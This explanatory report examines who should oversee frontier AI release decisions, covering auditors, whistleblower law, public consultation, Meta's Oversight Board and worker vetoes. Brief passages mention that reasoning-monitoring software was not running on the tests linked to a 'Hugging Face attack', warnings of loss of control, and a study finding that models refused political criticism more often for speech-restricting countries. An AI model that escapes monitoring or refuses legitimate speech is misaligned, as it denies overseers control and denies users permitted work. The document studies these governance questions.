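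Outside auditors may soon look at safety too. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

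Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The companies hire the auditors, so they presumably also choose and pay them. It is unclear whether the auditors will publish their findings or review individual releases. The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would face political pressure instead of a fine.

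Companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts, but the law limits the resulting conflict of interest. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress put independent directors in charge of hiring a listed company's auditor and created a body to inspect audit firms. AI companies could copy part of this by letting people outside management choose the safety auditor. OpenAI could give that choice to the SSC, and Anthropic's trust already approves the outside reviewers of the company's Risk Reports.

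An internal audit team would be less independent than an outside firm but could see more of a company's daily work. Jonas Schuett proposed such a team in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). The auditors would be company employees but would report to the board instead of the chief executive. They would check whether the company's risk management worked and tell the directors if it did not. They would not test models themselves.

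At OpenAI, such a team might have found that the software for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and could have told the board without waiting for executives to recognise the problem. Schuett accepts that internal audit slows a company down, that executives may gain influence over the auditors, and that the auditors may lack the skill to spot bad practices. Internal audit also does little for outsiders directly, because the findings normally stay within the company.

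### What protects a whistleblower?

Employees can give outsiders information that no audit or mandatory report contains. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports and keep their directors informed about them.

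This protection doesn't cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents, or a tester who goes to a journalist. The testers in the disputed launch would also have a difficult choice. They want another month because they don't yet know how dangerous the model is, but the law protects a warning about danger only if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial.

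Anthropic's listing gives its staff some additional protection. Federal law forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud, and the SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a large case. A tester could use these rules if they knew the company had lied to investors about its safeguards, but not if they only thought an honestly described launch was reckless.

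Disclosures have had some effect. OpenAI stopped threatening departing employees' equity after journalists exposed the practice, and private complaints from senior staff contributed to the board's decision to dismiss Altman in 2023. In the November complaint, Bonta's office quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

No whistleblower is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a particular release. Daniel Kokotajlo's account of the GPT-4 test in India, for example, appeared about a year and a half after the test. A tester with ten days before a launch needs to reach someone who can stop it, such as OpenAI's SSC, whereas an attorney general would first have to persuade a judge.

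## Can the public or employees be given a say?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked members of the public how AI should behave, in exercises with between a few hundred and about 81,000 participants. None of these exercises let participants decide whether to release or halt a model, and none of the companies promised in advance to follow the results. Employees can put more pressure on a company, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they threatened to leave, but no leading developer is known to give employees a vote on releases.

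### What have companies asked the public?

| Exercise | Who took part? | Who set the agenda? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project) | 1,002 American adults | The organisers chose the subject, and participants wrote most of the proposals | A research model, and later one principle for Claude |
| Democratic-inputs grants, 2023 (OpenAI) | Ten outside teams | OpenAI chose the subject, and the teams designed the methods | OpenAI went on to run its own studies |
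| Collective alignment survey, 2025 (OpenAI) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | Some of OpenAI's rules for how its models behave |
| Forums on generative AI, 2023 to 2025 (Meta) | Between 503 and 1,545 people each | Meta, joined by other companies in 2025 | Some chatbot features and default settings |
| Interviews, December 2025 (Anthropic) | 80,508 Claude users | Anthropic | No specific change that Anthropic has publicly linked to them |
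| Talks with religious and cultural groups, 2026 (Anthropic) | More than 15 groups | Anthropic | One experiment on Claude |

The public constitution gave participants the most control over content. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how a sample of Americans wrote an alternative to the constitution Anthropic was using at the time to train Claude. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's.

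To find principles with support across the whole sample, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, they estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. If everyone in one group and half of the other supported a statement, it would score 0.5, well below the cut-off of about 0.72. A majority therefore could not impose a principle that a minority strongly disliked.

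About half of the ideas in the constitution based on public input also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

The organisers still decided which proposals counted. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a change to the constitution could not give the model a way to do so. Excluding such proposals was sensible for the experiment, but it would presumably also have ruled out a proposal that Anthropic delay dangerous models. Anthropic later used one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, in training its Claude 3 models. The company sought outside feedback on the constitution it published in 2026, but did not put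 it to a public vote.

OpenAI began by paying outsiders to invent methods for public input, offering ten grants of $100,000 in 2023 for what its *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* calls "innovative democratic processes". By February 2025, it was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and it published a larger effort that August.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes that survey, in which each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and the disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

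OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. It was also less willing to change rules near the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that take priority.

Meta's forums give people more time to think. Participants read briefing materials, discuss them in groups of eight to ten, question experts, and answer a survey before and after. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps run the forums, but Meta decides which topics are suitable. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits that forum with influencing what the company's chatbots remember, how they notify users, and the choice of a more neutral default style.

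The forum in November 2025 came closer to questions of safety. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies asked 503 people in India and the United States how much AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, should do alone. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were wary of agents in medicine and finance but more open to them if users had to approve the final action. A release decision requires the same kind of judgement about which safeguards make a risk acceptable, but the companies did not ask participants whether to release any particular agent.

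Anthropic's interviews reached far more people but required less of each person. Claude interviewed users in 159 countries about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common worry was unreliability, which about 27% of people raised, followed by jobs and the economy at 22%. Everyone interviewed already used Claude, so the results leave out most of the people a cyberattack might harm.

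Anthropic also met scholars and clergy to discuss how good character forms. One session led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments, and Claude then misbehaved less often in several internal tests. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says only that such talks "might inform" Claude's constitution, training and tests. The company plans to meet legal scholars, psychologists and civic institutions next, partly to discuss how AI affects the distribution of power.

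### An outside board that can overrule Meta

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions about posts, but not about AI models. The company, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018 after scandals over users' data and political misinformation. Users who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the Board, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. The Board, whose members include academics and media veterans, chooses which cases to hear.

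Meta has legally committed itself to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings, but it can disregard the Board's wider recommendations, according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, for example, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video containing hate speech against refugees. But it could not rewrite Meta's rules on such videos, which it called "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" in September 2026, as Bell (2026) reports for Engadget.

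Meta appears to follow most of the recommendations, though the usual figure of 74% is generous. It comes from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), which counts 317 recommendations since 2021, and it includes those that Meta is still working on or says it already does. In an appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta lists 89 recommendations, of which 21 (24%) were complete and 49 were in progress. That list probably omits many that Meta completed earlier, so the true share lies between 24% and 74%.

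Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust, which makes it harder for Meta to punish the Board for one unwelcome ruling. But the Board still needs Meta to renew the funding. In 2024, Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that the Board did not disclose the latest amount.

An AI developer could copy several parts of this design. Meta agreed in advance to obey the Board's decisions on a clearly defined question, the Board publishes its reasons, and a user can start a case without Meta's permission. A developer could sign a similar contract giving an outside panel the power to delay a launch by 30 days at the safety team's request. The testers in the disputed launch could then get their extra month without persuading the chief executive.

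Meta's compliance is weak evidence that a developer would accept such a delay, because Meta loses almost nothing by removing one post. A panel would also depend on the developer for information about an unreleased model, whereas anyone can watch a video and judge whether it is hateful. And the Board usually rules after a post has appeared, but a ruling made after a model's release could come too late to stop someone from using it to attack a hospital.

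The Board has also started to examine AI models, though the companies it studied can ignore its findings. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*, the Board studied ten models from six companies and found that they refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, against 14% for countries with stronger protections.

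### Whom do Americans trust to decide?

The largest recent survey on this question comes from a developer, Anthropic (2026). The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The sample was representative of the United States by state, age, gender, education and ethnicity.

The survey measured which institutions people trust to decide how AI is developed and used. Independent experts came first with 43%. The federal government and international bodies each had 20%, state and local government had 19%, and AI companies came last with 15%. Frontier developers therefore have little legitimacy in the descriptive sense. This finding is more credible because it is unwelcome to the company that published it.

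Yet 71% of respondents said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 68% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats. People with low trust in government may still want officials to restrain companies, without wanting them to decide everything. Each respondent also picked the three measures they thought would best ensure AI serves humanity. Legal liability for harm came first with 47%, followed by putting safety before growth with 44%. Independent watchdogs "with real power" got 29%, and slowing development for safety got 27%.

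These answers support letting experts decide only if the experts are independent, which a company's own testers are not. The published results don't cover who should approve a particular model, so they don't show that people want to vote on releases themselves. Anthropic has since proposed that governments have the authority to block or recall dangerous AI deployments.

### Should employees have a veto?

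Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, would give power to the people who build the models. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, Ferreras (2025) argues that regulators will struggle to keep up because AI changes constantly and companies learn of the changes first. If regulators act early, they may stop useful work, and if they wait, they may end up with only the rules that companies will accept. Ferreras thinks whistleblower protection is too weak to solve this, partly because companies can offer departing staff generous payments and confidentiality agreements.

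Ferreras's proposal treats workers as "labor investors", who put their work into a company as shareholders put in money. Workers and shareholders would each elect a chamber. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and either could veto a major strategic decision. Ferreras compares a company that only shareholders govern to a Britain with a House of Lords and no House of Commons. Large German companies have a weaker version of this arrangement, in which workers elect half of the supervisory board but the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who has the deciding vote.

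If a release counted as a major strategic decision, the testers in the disputed launch could appeal to their colleagues as well as to executives. But testers are a small part of the staff, and engineers and salespeople who had spent a year preparing for the launch might easily outvote them. Most of those colleagues would know little more than the public about the test results.

Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to vote for the launch. Ferreras wants workers to counterbalance investors, but many workers at frontier developers are also investors, as OpenAI's staff were when they demanded Altman's return.

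Employees' financial stake in their company is a weaker objection to giving them a veto over releases than to letting them help choose managers. A veto could block a launch but not force one, so even if employees approved every release, the public would be about as safe as it is now. The main danger is that executives would cite the vote as proof that a model was safe. If employees helped choose managers, however, those worried about their shares could protect a chief executive whom the board had good reason to dismiss.

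A company could reduce the conflict by giving the veto to representatives of the safety staff and paying them in cash instead of shares. Most workers would then have no vote, so the plan would lose much of its democratic appeal. It would still be useful at a company such as Meta, where one founder controls the shareholder vote. But even a well-designed workers' chamber would not represent the hospital patient, who doesn't work at the company.

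### Could the public help to decide on a release?

Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues for participation on the principle that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. Participation can also improve the decision. Patients and nurses, for example, know more than testers about what happens when a hospital loses its records.

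Secrecy is a serious obstacle, because a company can't show a thousand people how its model breaks into computers. It could show a dozen people who had agreed to keep the details confidential. Developers already trust some outsiders with confidential information. Anthropic, for example, is giving a team from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. But a dozen people would represent the public less well than a thousand, and one of them could still leak the details.

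The launch is also only ten days away, and a proper forum takes much longer to organise. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* argues that companies are already deploying agents, so "decisions are de facto being made" while the public debate continues. The project therefore tries to collect opinions quickly, but a quick poll loses the discussion that makes a forum valuable. It would be better to consult people before any launch is pending. A panel could spend months considering, for example, how much time hospitals should get to repair their software before a company releases a model that can attack it. Staff could then apply the panel's answer within days, and they could keep emergency powers to halt a model.

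Some evidence supports the objection that the public knows too little. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. OpenAI found that its participants judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and release decisions largely involve such trade-offs. But neither exercise gave people much time to learn, as Meta's forums do. A panel could also set an acceptable level of risk and leave the technical tests to specialists.

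It is harder to say which public should take part. OpenAI's survey included people in Kenya and India, but only those who could read English, and about a third of its participants lived in the United States. No panel could fairly represent everyone a model might harm. But a few executives and directors now decide for all of them, and people chosen by lot from ten countries would represent the world better, although nobody would have elected them either.

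A company could also use consultation to make its own decisions look more acceptable. OpenAI says a key goal of its survey was "increasing legitimacy", but it chose the prompts and decided which changes to adopt. If a consultation can't change the outcome, it may make people trust the company more without giving them a good reason to. A developer could address this by promising beforehand to follow a panel's answer on one narrow question, such as the length of that repair period for hospitals.
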